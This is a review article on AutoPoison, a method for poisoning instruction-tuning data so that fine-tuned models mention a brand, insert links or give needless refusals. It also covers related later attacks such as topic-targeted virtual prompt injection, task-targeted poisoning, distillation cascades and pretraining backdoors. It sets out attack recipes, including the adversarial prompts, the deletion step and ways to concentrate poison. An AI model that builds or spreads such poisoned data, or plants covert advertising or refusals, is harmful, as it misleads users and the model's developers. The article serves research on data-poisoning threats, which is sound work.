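# AutoPoison: automated data poisoning of instruction tuning

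## How AutoPoison makes a poisoned example

AutoPoison is a method of data poisoning, which means changing what a machine-learning model learns by adding or altering some of its training examples. An attacker asks one language model to write fluent answers that show a chosen behaviour, such as naming a brand, and adds them to a dataset that somebody else will use to train another model. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), Shu, Wang and colleagues poisoned between 1% and 10% of the fine-tuning data to make models mention McDonald's in answers unrelated to food and refuse harmless questions. The models' prose stayed about as fluent as before.

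### Instruction tuning and the people who supply its data

After pretraining, a language model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers use instruction tuning to teach it to answer instead. They fine-tune the model (train it further) on pairs of instructions and good responses.

Instruction tuning takes far less data than pretraining, which often runs through trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words). Shu and colleagues point to developers who got good results from about 10,000 conversations. *LIMA* (2023) reported competitive answers after fine-tuning on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, though the model was less robust than a commercial product.

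The usual explanation is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly selects the format and style in which it expresses that knowledge. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more fine-tuning. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since nobody had specified what "knowledge" meant here. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to fix that by measuring the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task, and how short it can get if it may use a pretrained model's weights. Programs of about 151 kilobytes, the size of a small image, could adapt models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to perform strongly on some tasks. The critics are also partly supported, because getting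 the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes.

None of that work concerns poisoning, but it suggests that an attacker only has to change how often a pretrained model produces certain text. The model's pretraining data already included mentions of McDonald's, and the model already has most of what it needs to write a polite refusal.

Instruction-tuning data often comes from strangers. More than 13,000 volunteers wrote and ranked replies for *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) through a web app, with content moderation and spam filtering. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues pointed to Super-NaturalInstructions, an academic collection that encouraged anyone to submit, and to OpenAI, which gathered prompts from its customers. Organisations still typically depend on crowdsourced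 or open-source instruction data that is difficult to vet, according to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning attacks, assumes that practitioners download unverified datasets from public repositories such as Hugging Face.

AutoPoison works on the response in a training example, so someone who publishes or edits a dataset could carry out the attack in this form, but someone who only writes prompts could not. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the training that follows pretraining, uses public datasets. One of them takes some of its prompts from a large collection of human conversations with chatbots, but language models generated the responses in several of the datasets.

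*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) raises a related objection, that attacks on instruction data such as AutoPoison assume access to a late stage of training that arbitrary people on the web cannot reach. This objection seems right for a laboratory that writes all its instruction data in house, but much weaker for a team that downloads it.

### What the attacker may and may not do

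A threat model describes what an attacker can and cannot do. In AutoPoison's threat model, the attacker can only add some examples to the victim's training data, and has no control over the training run or the finished model. Because the attacker also cannot see inside the victim model, they cannot use the older kind of poisoning that computes its examples from the model's gradients.

Shu and colleagues also require the poison to be "clean-label", a term from work on classifiers. A clean-label attacker uses only examples whose labels look correct to a human checker. In a dirty-label attack on a system that sorts film reviews, by contrast, the attacker might label a negative review "positive", and anyone who looked at the example would see the mistake.

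Instruction data for a chatbot mostly has no correct label, because requests like "Give me three ideas for a fun dinner party" have no single right answer. Shu and colleagues therefore treat the response itself as the label, and require it to be grammatical, meaningful and an actual response to the instruction. This rules out random tokens but allows a gratuitous plug for a burger chain, as long as it reads like an answer.

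This rule is much looser than the one for classifiers, because it concerns how an example looks, not whether it is correct. Refusals come closest to breaking it. "I cannot answer that, because..." is fluent and on topic, but a checker who noticed that the question was harmless and cared whether the response was helpful would have good reason to reject it.

### The pipeline

Start from a clean training example *X* = {*p*, *r*}, where *p* is the instruction and *r* the response. (Some examples also carry an input, such as a sentence to proofread, which the paper's notation leaves out.) The attacker then does three things:

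1. Write an adversarial context, a short text that asks for the wanted behaviour, and put it in front of *p*. Call the joined text *p*<sub>adv</sub>.
2. Send *p*<sub>adv</sub> to an oracle model *O*, by default OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, and collect its response, *r*<sub>adv</sub> = *O*(*p*<sub>adv</sub>).
3. Discard *p*<sub>adv</sub> and store the example as *X*<sub>adv</sub> = {*p*, *r*<sub>adv</sub>}.

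(The paper is a little loose with *p*<sub>adv</sub>, which sometimes stands for the context alone. The oracle always receives the joined text.)

The paper illustrates this with the dinner party. The clean instruction is "Give me three ideas for a fun dinner party." The attacker puts in front of it: "Answer the following question and include "McDonald's" in your answer". The oracle obliges with a McDonald's-themed party, at which guests dress up as their favourite McDonald's characters and enjoy a meal and a game night. What goes into the dataset is the original question, word for word, followed by the McDonald's party. (The same party idea turns up later in the paper as the output of a poisoned model, so the diagram may be an illustration and not a record from the dataset.)

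The attack depends on deleting the context in step 3. If the context stayed in, the victim model would learn to mention McDonald's when told to, which any decent instruction-following model already does. Without the context, the example pairs an ordinary question with an answer that mentions the brand unprompted, and fine-tuning teaches the victim to do the same. The deletion also removes the only text that would expose the attacker.

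The refusal attack changes only the context, which becomes "Tell me why you cannot answer the following question". The oracle then gives an excuse fitted to each question, so the refusals can differ from one another. Shu and colleagues wanted plausible excuses because chatbots already explain their legitimate refusals, such as when they decline to say how to make a bomb or say that they cannot see a photograph. A user may therefore not find another explained refusal odd. Unlike the brand attack, which still gives the user some party ideas, the refusal attack gives no help at all.

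The method needs only one call to the oracle per example and no optimisation. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle does not always follow the context, and suggest that a stronger attack might filter out the failures. In their experiments, they drew poisoned examples from a pool of 5,200 and used them to replace the clean versions of the same examples. This kept the dataset at a constant size and means they tested altered examples rather than added ones.

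### Why fluent poison might be easy to learn

Fine-tuning on an example raises the model's probability of the response *r* given the instruction *p*. It does this by lowering the loss −log *P*(*r* | *p*), summed over the tokens of *r*. If that probability is already high, the loss is low and little training is needed.

Shu and colleagues reason that because a language model wrote *r*<sub>adv</sub>, the text should have low entropy for a language model, meaning it is easy to predict. They therefore expect that training can make the poisoned response likely "without a severe change in behavior". A human-written or clumsily edited response would be harder to predict, and training a model to produce it might disturb the model's other behavior.

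The hypothesis is reasonable, but the paper does not test it in isolation. GPT-4 wrote the clean responses in the training set, so the paper has no human-written training answers to compare with the oracle's. The comparison attack, which inserts a fixed phrase or a stock refusal, differs from AutoPoison in variety and coherence as well as predictability.

Later work on unpoisoned data gives this some support. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. For two open models, answers from GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and other language models consistently had lower perplexity than human answers. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) found that reference solutions to a set of small Python problems had an average perplexity of 4.83 for Llama 3 8B Instruct,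 against 1.16 for solutions the model had written itself (1 would mean perfectly predictable). They then fine-tuned several models on each kind of solution. Google's small Gemma 2 2B lost about 38% of its performance on other tasks after training on the reference solutions, and about 8% after training on its own.

So model-written text seems to leave a model's other abilities more or less intact. Whether low entropy also helps the poisoning work is much less clear. The oracle's answer is likely given *p*<sub>adv</sub>, which explicitly requests the brand. But the victim model is given only *p*, and "McDonald's" is an unlikely word after a plain question about dinner parties. If it were likely, the model would already mention the brand without being poisoned. The poisoned answer is probably mostly predictable prose, with a few surprising words that teach the model to mention the brand. The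 paper's perplexity scores cover whole passages, so they cannot separate the two.

### Two attacks from the same year

In 2023, before AutoPoison, two other groups published poisoning attacks on instruction tuning. Shu and colleagues define their contribution largely by how it differs from those attacks.

Wan and colleagues used a trigger, a phrase that switches the bad behaviour on. Their standard example was "James Bond", and the aim was to make a model judge any text containing the name as positive. To find good poison they scored candidate texts with

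φ(*x*) = Norm(count(*x*)) − Norm(*P*(positive | *x*)),

where count(*x*) is the number of times the trigger appears and Norm rescales each quantity to run from 0 to 1. High scorers mention Bond often and look negative to an existing model. The group labelled such texts positive and mixed them in. With 100 of them, the poisoned model misclassified 92.8% of the negative test passages that mentioned Bond, on tasks it had never trained on. In a cruder variant the training response simply repeated the trigger, and the model more or less broke: on inputs with the trigger its answers averaged two characters.

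In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) changed only the instructions in the training data, not the texts or labels. They showed ChatGPT six examples with flipped labels, asked it for the most plausible instruction that would lead to those labels, and attached that instruction to correctly labelled training examples. The trained model then tended to give the attacker's chosen label whenever the instruction appeared. The attack success rate (the share of targeted test inputs on which the attacker gets the wanted behaviour) was above 90% across four classification datasets. Chaowei Xiao is an author of both this paper and the AutoPoison paper, and both attacks use a chatbot to write the poison.

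Both groups mainly wanted wrong or broken outputs. Shu and colleagues wanted usable answers biased in the attacker's favor, and they claim to be the first to study the "exploitability" of instruction-tuned models in this sense. They also describe their clean-label setting as more practical than Wan and colleagues' setting.

The claim about the goal is consistent with these two papers, but the claim about the setting is too broad. Wan and colleagues also had no access to the victim model, and a clean-label version of their sentiment attack reached 55.6% with 100 examples. They did not have clean-label poison for free-form answers. A later version of the paper by Xu and colleagues also includes an attack similar to the refusal attack, which makes models abstain whenever they receive the poisoned instruction, but it still uses a trigger.

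An attack without a trigger can be easier to detect. Wan and colleagues count it as a strength of triggers that the model behaves normally on most inputs, which gives its developers little to notice. A model that AutoPoison has trained to mention McDonald's may do so to any user, including someone testing it before release. Shu and colleagues write of changing behaviour "in targeted situations", but neither of their two main attacks includes a condition that limits the behaviour to particular situations. They also note that a model's owner could use the method deliberately to build advertising into the product. Such an owner would not mind if testers noticed the behaviour.

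## The 2023 experiments on brand mentions and needless refusals

Shu and colleagues call the brand attack content injection, a term that also covers planting a phrase or a link, and they call the refusal attack over-refusal. In their 2023 experiments, both attacks changed the models' behaviour, including on test questions quite unlike the training ones. But even when one in ten training examples was poisoned, the brand or the refusal appeared in less than a tenth of the answers.

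### The shared design

The victim models were three sizes of OPT, a family of pretrained language models that Meta released in 2022. They had 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Shu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 52,000 English instructions with GPT-4's answers, making three passes through the data in batches of 128 examples. They took these settings from Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model that Stanford researchers had built from the 7-billion-parameter Llama, and did not search for settings that might suit OPT better.

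The poison ratio is the share of fine-tuning examples that are poisoned, and the experiments used 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. At 1%, the dataset contains 520 poisoned examples, or about 1.3 per batch on average. At 10%, it contains the whole pool of 5,200, or about 13 per batch. Even 520 examples is more than half the size of the LIMA training set. A single volunteer on a moderated crowdsourcing project would probably struggle to slip in that many, but someone who publishes the dataset would not.

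The test questions came from databricks-dolly-15k, a set of 15,011 instructions with human-written answers. Its mix of tasks differs from that of the training set, so a model that mentions McDonald's when answering these questions is probably generalizing from its training rather than repeating a training example.

The models answered by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. Suppose a model has learned to give a McDonald's answer 10% of the time. It would mention the brand in roughly 10% of its answers if it drew tokens at random, but under greedy decoding it will do so only where "McDonald's" is the most probable continuation. Deployed chatbots usually draw at random to some extent, so their users might see the behaviour more or less often than these tests suggest. The paper has no experiment that would show which.

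The main results come from 48 fine-tuned models, 16 of each size. Two attacks, two ways of making poison and four poisoning ratios give 16 combinations, so each point on the main charts seems to rest on a single training run. Shu and colleagues repeated some runs with three different random draws of poisoned examples, at ratios up to 5%, but they do not name the model they used for these repeats.

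### Brand mentions

Shu and colleagues measured content injection by keyphrase occurrence, the percentage of test answers that contain the target phrase. Each answer counts once, no matter how often it repeats the phrase. The measure is easy to check but a bit crude, because it also counts answers that insult the brand and answers where mentioning McDonald's is appropriate, such as a reply to a question about burger chains.

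The comparison attack, called the hand-crafted baseline, inserts the words "at McDonald's" at a random place in the original answer. A made-up example is a recipe that tells the reader to "boil the at McDonald's eggs".

Mentions rose with the poison ratio for both methods, and AutoPoison had the larger effect. The paper gives the rates only in a chart whose vertical axis is labeled up to 6%, so the highest rate was probably near 6%, or about 900 of the 15,011 answers. Reaching it would have taken far more than 1% poison. Wan and colleagues had a far higher success rate, but their attack had to work only on texts that mentioned James Bond. AutoPoison's poisoned examples were a random sample of all requests, so the test questions contained no trigger for mentioning McDonald's. An advertiser might also prefer a mention in one answer in twenty to a mention in every answer, which users would quickly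 notice.

The comparison with the baseline shows that fluent poison works better than clumsy poison, but not that an attacker needs a language model to write it. The baseline puts a phrase at a random point in each answer, so the phrase is unlikely at any particular point and greedy decoding will seldom choose it. Random insertion also breaks the grammar of many answers, which violates the clean-label rule that the baseline was supposed to share with AutoPoison. A fairer baseline would have added a fixed but fluent sentence to the end of each answer, such as a recommendation to stop at McDonald's on the way home. That would need no oracle model, and a victim model might learn it easily.

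Two odd but harmless sample outputs illustrate what the poisoned models had learned. Asked for bad ideas for cologne scents, one model proposed "McDonald's Egg McMuffin and Bacon". Asked about hot-spring villages in Japan, OPT-1.3B trained with 5% poisoned data listed some villages and then added, much like a real advertisement, that a visitor in a hurry could "grab a quick bite at McDonald's".

Others are wrong. A poisoned model put McDonald's first in a list of Sweden's most famous companies, ahead of Ikea. Another described a *Calvin and Hobbes* strip in which Calvin tries to talk Hobbes into going to McDonald's, where the clean model had replied that it had no favourites. Shu and colleagues write that a user would find it hard to tell that the model was corrupted, because it still follows the instruction. That seems right for the hot springs answer but doubtful for the Swedish list. It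 is also hard to know how much the poisoning contributed to these errors, since the clean OPT-1.3B made things up too. For example, it expanded REST, a common style of web interface, as "Resource Efficient Streaming".

The attack also did not reliably flatter the brand. When a user asked for an unpopular opinion, one poisoned model's response described McDonald's as "a terrible fast food chain", which counts as a success under the measure. The adversarial context had instructed the oracle only to include the name. A real advertiser would presumably ask for praise, and the 2023 experiments do not show how well praise would carry over to the poisoned model.

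### Needless refusals

Refusals are harder to count than brand names. A model may apologize and then answer the question anyway, so a search for "I'm sorry" would overcount refusals. Shu and colleagues counted only informative refusals, which decline the request and give a reason. They used GPT-3.5-turbo, which had also generated the poisoned data, to classify each answer as a refusal without reasons, a refusal with reasons, no refusal, or none of these.

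The judge received the answer but not the question, so it could detect that an answer gave a reason, but not whether the reason made sense or the request was harmless. Shu and colleagues read some of its verdicts and largely agreed with them, but they report no rate of agreement and say that a broader human study should calibrate the measure.

To save money, the researchers also sent the judge only answers containing the phrase "as an AI", which appears in every refusal in the training examples. This filter would have missed refusals worded differently, so the counts may be too low.

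As the poison ratio rose, informative refusals became more common with AutoPoison and rarer with the hand-crafted baseline. The labels on this chart run up to 400 refusals, which would be about 2.7% of the test set.

AutoPoison won by a wide margin, but the baseline could hardly have done well. Its poisoned examples all give the same apology, that the assistant does "not have the capability to follow the given instruction", which Shu and colleagues do not regard as a specific reason. (The judge might have counted it as one, since its instructions gave a language model's limitations as an example of a reason, but the researchers also removed duplicate copies of the apology from the baseline's outputs.) As the poisoning ratio rose, the apology presumably displaced the explained refusals that a clean model occasionally gives, for instance when asked for its personal preferences. A model that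 learned to give the apology every time would have refused all 15,011 requests, making it useless to its owner, and still scored about zero.

The measure fits the attacker's aim of avoiding detection, since users would soon notice a chatbot that repeated one sentence. But it cannot show which attack made the models refuse more, because the paper has no count of all refusals, with or without reasons.

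The excuses vary in quality. Asked about a broken air conditioner, a poisoned model replied that it had no access to the device and recommended a technician, which many users would accept. Asked which US state produces the most pineapples, OPT-1.3B trained on data that was 5% poisoned answered that it lacked real-time information, although the clean version had named Hawaii. The answer to "How do airplanes fly?" is barely a refusal, since the model offered a general answer but not a detailed one, then gave neither. Shu and colleagues call the reasons "convincing to human users", but they did not test them on any users, and they picked all the published examples from answers that the judge had already accepted.

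### Other phrases, prompts and oracles

McDonald's appears often in pretraining data, so the attack might have worked only because the brand was so common. To check, Shu and colleagues tried to inject three other things into OPT-350M at a 5% ratio: "Ristorante Pecorino", an Italian restaurant whose name rarely appears in pretraining data; "Snake Emporium", a made-up brand; and a link to a YouTube video. All three worked, and the made-up brand worked best.

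The paper does not explain this result. One possibility is that a model has few existing associations with an invented name, so nothing limits where it uses the name. Another is that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a different kind of answer when it had to include an unfamiliar business, perhaps by building the whole answer around it. Either way, the attack does not require the model to have prior knowledge of the brand. The absolute numbers were again small. The chart's labels stop at 200 mentions, or about 1.3% of the test answers.

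The link result may matter more in practice, because users can follow a link. Shu and colleagues counted only exact copies of the address, including its string of arbitrary characters, and still found that the attack worked "surprisingly well". This is perhaps less surprising given that, at 5% poisoning, the model trains on 2,600 poisoned examples three times each, which is plenty for memorising one short string.

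In sample outputs, the larger poisoned model, OPT-1.3B, presented the link as a guide to the Wisconsin ballot, help with planning a first date, and a recipe for Chantilly cream. Shu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model understood what a YouTube link is. A simpler reading is that it had learned to introduce the link as whatever the user had asked for. That would be enough for an attacker who wants clicks. Shu and colleagues point out that someone could use the method for search engine optimisation, to steer a chatbot's users to a particular website.

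The victim models produced a larger number of informative refusals when Shu and colleagues gave the oracle a standing instruction to act as a "cautious assistant" and explain why it could not comply, instead of putting a sentence in front of each question. The gain could come from better excuses or just from the oracle refusing more often, and the experiment does not separate the two. The labels on the chart of these results go up to 80 refusals, or about 0.5% of the test set, so the improvement is over a low starting point.

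They also replaced GPT-3.5-turbo with Llama-2-chat-13B, a much smaller model that anyone could download, to generate the content-injection poison for OPT-1.3B. The effect was comparable. This is probably the most useful variation for judging the threat, because it means an attacker does not need a commercial provider, which might notice thousands of requests to mention the same brand and block the account. The result also makes sense because working a brand name into an answer about dinner parties does not take a very capable model.

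### Are larger models easier to poison?

In the main content injection experiment, larger OPT models mentioned McDonald's more often. Shu and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' stronger language modelling and better generalisation, and warn that models may become easier to poison as they improve. Wan and colleagues reported the same trend in 2023 for their trigger attack.

The paper's evidence for this idea is thin, and some of it suggests the opposite. The idea is still plausible, because a larger model might be better at learning "mention McDonald's" as a general habit from a few hundred examples and at finding places in new answers where the name fits.

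The pattern of larger models being more vulnerable did not hold for refusals. The middle model, OPT-1.3B, learned to refuse fastest, and the paper gives no reason. Chance could explain this if each result comes from a single run. The "as an AI" filter could also explain it if the models differed in how faithfully they copied that phrase. Or the relation between size and vulnerability may depend on the behaviour, which matches the introduction's claim that larger models are more vulnerable to "certain target behaviors".

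The training settings could also have produced some of the size effect. Shu and colleagues trained OPT-350M with Alpaca's learning rate (how far each batch moves the model's parameters), which came from a model about twenty times larger, with 7 billion parameters. Small models often need a higher learning rate, so OPT-350M may have been less affected by the poisoned data partly because it learned less from its training data in general.

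The Llama results fit even less well with the idea that better language models are more vulnerable. Shu and colleagues ran the content injection attack on Llama-7B and Llama-2-7B, which are close in size to OPT-6.7B but better language models. If greater ability made models more vulnerable, both should have mentioned McDonald's more often than OPT-6.7B did. At poisoning ratios up to 5%, Llama-7B mentioned it about as often as OPT-6.7B, and Llama-2-7B, the newest of the three, mentioned it less. Shu and colleagues conclude that the more recent model is more robust at those ratios. Because only one model was more robust, the results don't show whether the cause was its pretraining data, some other difference or chance.

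All of these models were small, and most were already dated when the paper appeared. The experiments also used a single instruction-tuning dataset and stopped after fine-tuning. Developers of commercial chatbots usually go on to train them with human or automated feedback, which might or might not weaken the habit. In 2026, *PoisonForge* tested attacks that target particular tasks on a wider range of models, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, and found no consistent relationship between size and vulnerability.

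## Reproductions and later attacks

In 2026 researchers repeated both AutoPoison attacks on newer models. The brand attack worked about as well as it had in 2023, and the refusal attack seemed to work much better. By then other groups had reached far higher success rates with far fewer poisoned examples, mostly by targeting one topic or one kind of task.

### The 2026 reproduction

The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* poisoned 10% of the 52,000-example Alpaca training set and fine-tuned three models on it: Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 billion. It then tested each model on 500 Alpaca instructions.

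From smallest to largest, the models mentioned McDonald's in 4.0%, 7.4% and 6.2% of their responses. These rates are close to the peak of about 6% in the chart by Shu and colleagues, despite different models and test questions. The 2026 test was probably a little easier, because its instructions were the same kind as those used in training. The counts are small (4.0% is 20 responses), so the differences between the three models may be due to chance.

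The refusal attack made the models refuse 27.0%, 26.6% and 24.4% of normal instructions, about ten times the 2023 peak. Much of this gap could come from differences in how refusals were counted. Shu and colleagues counted only refusals that gave a reason and contained "as an AI", while the survey's figure covers refusals of any kind. Elsewhere the survey detects refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry", which would have inflated the count if it used the same method here.

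The survey's AutoPoison results include no unpoisoned model for comparison, but *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) has a rough substitute, the same 1-billion-parameter Llama trained on clean Alpaca data. That model refused 2.8% of a sample of databricks-dolly-15k questions and never mentioned McDonald's. The questions and the judge differed from the survey's, but poisoning probably caused most of the 27%.

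The refusal rate of about 25% from 10% poison is still odd, because a model that cannot distinguish poisoned questions from clean ones gets the lowest training loss by refusing about 10% of the time. One possible explanation is greedy decoding, if the survey used it. Refusals tend to open with the same few words, whereas ordinary answers open in many different ways, so a refusal could have the most probable first word even when an ordinary answer is more likely overall. Greedy decoding would not favor a brand name in this way, because the name can appear anywhere in an answer.

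The survey also has a result that goes against the original paper. In a separate test, its authors trained the same three models on 2,000 examples each in English, Chinese and French, and poisoned 200 of the examples in either English or Chinese. They used two poisoning methods. The first inserted "at McDonald's", or the Chinese equivalent, at a random place in the answer, as in the 2023 hand-crafted baseline. The second used GPT-5.1 to rewrite the answer so that the phrase fitted naturally.

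Poisoning a model in one language never affected its answers in another. Within the poisoned language, the crude insertions worked better than the fluent rewrites except on the 3-billion-parameter Llama in English, where the rewrites led by 1.0% to 0.7%, or about three answers to two.

The survey suggests that a natural rewrite makes the phrase less conspicuous and so harder to memorise, which is nearly the opposite of Shu and colleagues' argument that fluent poison is easy to learn. But in this test GPT-5.1 edited existing answers, whereas AutoPoison's oracle writes new ones and may build the whole answer around the brand, as it did with the McDonald's party. The 2023 advantage may have come from the brand's prominence rather than fluency, and neither set of experiments separates the two.

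### Poison aimed at one topic

A month after AutoPoison appeared, *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav et al., 2023) described a very similar pipeline. The attacker chooses a topic, such as Joe Biden, and an instruction, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." The rest works as in AutoPoison, except that all the questions concern the chosen topic instead of being drawn at random from an existing dataset.

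Yan and colleagues compared the two attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, using 520 poisoned examples (1%) for each. The table gives the percentage of responses to questions about the topic, or to Python problems, that showed the behaviour the attacker wanted.

| Attacker's goal | Clean model | AutoPoison | Virtual Prompt Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about Joe Biden | 0.0 | 10.5 | 44.5 |
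| Negative about OpenAI | 6.0 | 34.5 | 72.0 |
| Negative about abortion | 10.0 | 22.0 | 32.0 |
| Positive about Joe Biden | 82.5 | 88.0 | 93.0 |
| Positive about OpenAI | 82.0 | 92.0 | 97.0 |
| Positive about abortion | 35.5 | 50.5 | 73.0 |
| Extra line in Python code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.6 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AutoPoison. Few random Alpaca instructions concern Biden or ask for Python code, so most of AutoPoison's 520 examples probably contributed little to the attack. An attacker with one of these goals would pick relevant questions, and AutoPoison's pipeline would work on those too. The table shows how much the choice of questions matters.

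The attack also needed very few poisoned examples. With 52, about 40% of responses to questions about Biden were negative, and with 26, 26% were. The effect levelled off at around 520 examples, probably because some questions, such as which president Biden served under, leave no room for criticism. Even the model that wrote the poisoned examples gave negative answers only 44.0% of the time when the researchers explicitly told it to. The bias lowered GPT-4's average rating of the answers about Biden from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10.

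The 2026 survey also repeated this attack. With 1% poison, its three models inserted the extra line in 64.5% to 71.5% of responses to Python requests, and in at most 1.5% of responses to comparable requests on other topics. The Biden attack was supposed to produce negative answers, but none were negative and about 70% were positive. The survey treats this as a successful attack that pushed in the wrong direction. A simpler explanation is that the attack had no effect, since Yan and colleagues' clean model was already positive about Biden 82.5% of the time.

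### Poison aimed at one task

*PoisonForge* ties the behaviour to a type of task. In its main experiment, the attacker wants a model to mention a target whenever it writes a poem from a title. The target may be a fixed word, such as "Guatemala", or any member of a category, such as Central American countries. The training set has 1,000 clean examples from 20 other tasks and 10 poisoned poems.

Across 12 models and 16 versions of the attack, the average success rate was 38.8%. Every model except Mistral-7B exceeded 70% on the version it was most vulnerable to, and Qwen3-8B reached 91.5%. On other tasks, the models mentioned the target in 0.47% of answers on average, though two averaged more than 1%. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a method for auditing poisoned models, uses the same threat model.

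Concentrating the poison in one task helps the attack because fewer clean examples counteract it. AutoPoison's clean and poisoned questions come from the same pool, so every clean answer trains the model to answer such questions without mentioning McDonald's. When all the poison is in poems, only the clean poems have this effect. In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 examples that includes 200 poems, poisoning 100 of the poems gives a poison ratio of 1% overall but 50% among poems. The clean examples from other tasks even help the attacker, because they train the model not to show the behaviour in those tasks, where a tester might notice it.

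In *PoisonForge*, none of the clean examples came from the target task, so every poem in the fine-tuning data was poisoned even though the overall poison ratio was only 1%. This setup seems to favor the attacker. A general-purpose instruction dataset would probably contain some clean poems, which might make the success rate a good deal lower.

The results also varied a lot with the details of the attack. Including a fixed word five times in each poisoned poem gave an average success rate of 57.7%, compared with 26.0% when it appeared once. Longer outputs were harder to poison. Two other writing tasks had average success rates of 22.0% and 12.3%. The lower rate was for writing stories around supplied facts, which leaves less room for other content.

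The 2023 experiments used greedy decoding, which could have distorted the rates. In *PoisonForge*, the decoding method made almost no difference, with success averaging 38.4% under greedy decoding and 38.9% under random sampling. This is somewhat reassuring, although a behaviour as rare as AutoPoison's brand mentions could be more sensitive to the decoding method.

The training method mattered far more. Most of the *PoisonForge* experiments used LoRA, which uses fewer resources than full fine-tuning because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters alone. On three models, the average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning, which updates all the parameters. *PoisonForge* suggests that full fine-tuning dilutes the poison by spreading the updates over more parameters. But the LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times higher, which could explain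 part of the gap. The experiments by Yan and colleagues and those in the survey all used full fine-tuning, and their topic-based attacks still worked, though with hundreds of poisoned examples instead of 10.

### Advertising that passes from teacher to student

Developers often make small models by distillation, in which a larger "teacher" model writes answers and a smaller "student" model trains on them. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, tested whether poison in the teacher's training data would carry over to the student. They added 25 poisoned examples to a teacher's 10,000 training examples. The poisoned examples were product-review summaries that advertised an invented company called Gibble.

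The teacher advertised Gibble in 69.4% of its review summaries and the student in 76.9%. Neither model advertised it on other tasks. Chaudhari and colleagues say that distillation amplified the bias. The difference between these two models is within the variation between training runs, but students also exceeded their teachers in three other teacher-student pairs. As in *PoisonForge*, the teacher's clean data contained no examples of the target task.

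A second version of the attack is closer to AutoPoison because it is meant to spread the advertising as widely as possible. The researchers used 50 poisoned examples, drawn from the ten tasks that the student would later train on. The teacher advertised Gibble in 69.2% of its answers on those ten tasks. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher advertised it in only 5.6% of its answers, but the student did so in 33.4%.

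The student's training data helps explain its higher rate. The data consisted of 5,000 answers from the teacher, and if about 69% of them contained advertising, the teacher had turned 50 poisoned examples into roughly 3,500. With so few clean answers, little in the data linked advertising to particular tasks. In the review-summary attack, by contrast, nine of the student's ten tasks were clean, and the student advertised only in the tenth.

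Full fine-tuning did not prevent this kind of attack. Chaudhari and colleagues trained all of the teacher's parameters and used a phishing link as the poison. The teacher inserted the link in 82.8% of its answers on the target task, and the student in 92.2%.

### AutoPoison's datasets in a different attack

Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich used the AutoPoison data in an attack called FAB, which does not alter the victim's dataset. The attacker publishes a model that behaves normally until somebody fine-tunes it on their own harmless data. The researchers specified the hidden behaviour with an updated version of the McDonald's dataset and the original refusal dataset.

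Before fine-tuning, the altered models mentioned McDonald's in 0.3% of answers. After a user fine-tuned them on mathematics problems, the rate reached 65.3% for Microsoft's Phi-2, and refusals reached 25.2% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama. Fine-tuning on Alpaca-style instructions left brand mentions below 1%, presumably because the model learns from that data to answer ordinary questions normally. These rates are weak evidence of how well poisoned data works, since the FAB attacker controls the model's parameters. The results do show that other attackers can reuse AutoPoison's datasets as ready-made examples of a behaviour.

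### Model size

The warning that larger models may be easier to poison has had mixed support. The three models in the 2026 reproduction showed no steady trend, but they covered a narrow range of sizes. Yan and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter Alpaca was about as easy to poison into writing negatively about Biden as the 7-billion-parameter version, but harder to poison into inserting the extra line of code. They suggest the larger model was better at ignoring the irrelevant line as noise.

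*PoisonForge* found that model size made no consistent difference across 864 combinations of model and attack, and this held when the analysis controlled for the other factors. However, the two largest models had the highest average success rates on the poem task, at 52.2% and 47.6%. Both belong to the Qwen2 family, which may explain their higher rates better than size does.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied poisoning during pretraining. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made the models write gibberish only after a certain trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were too few. Larger models train on more text, so they were easier to poison in the sense that the same 250 documents made up a smaller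 share of their data, 0.00016% of the tokens for the largest model.

### Ratio or count?

Nearly all of these papers describe the amount of poison as a percentage, which only predicts the outcome if clean data dilutes the poison. Souly and colleagues tested for this dilution in fine-tuning too. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and varied the harmless training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For a given number of poisoned examples, the increase barely changed the attack's success rate. They got the same result with GPT-3.5-turbo.

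This probably does not carry over to AutoPoison's original attacks, which have no trigger, so every clean example contradicts the poison. When an attack uses a trigger, clean examples do not contradict the poison because they never contain the trigger. If a dataset has 520 McDonald's answers to random questions, adding 100,000 ordinary answers should make the model mention the brand less often, as the earlier argument about training loss suggests. Shu and colleagues kept their dataset the same size, so the ratio and the count of poisoned examples changed together, and their results cannot confirm this.

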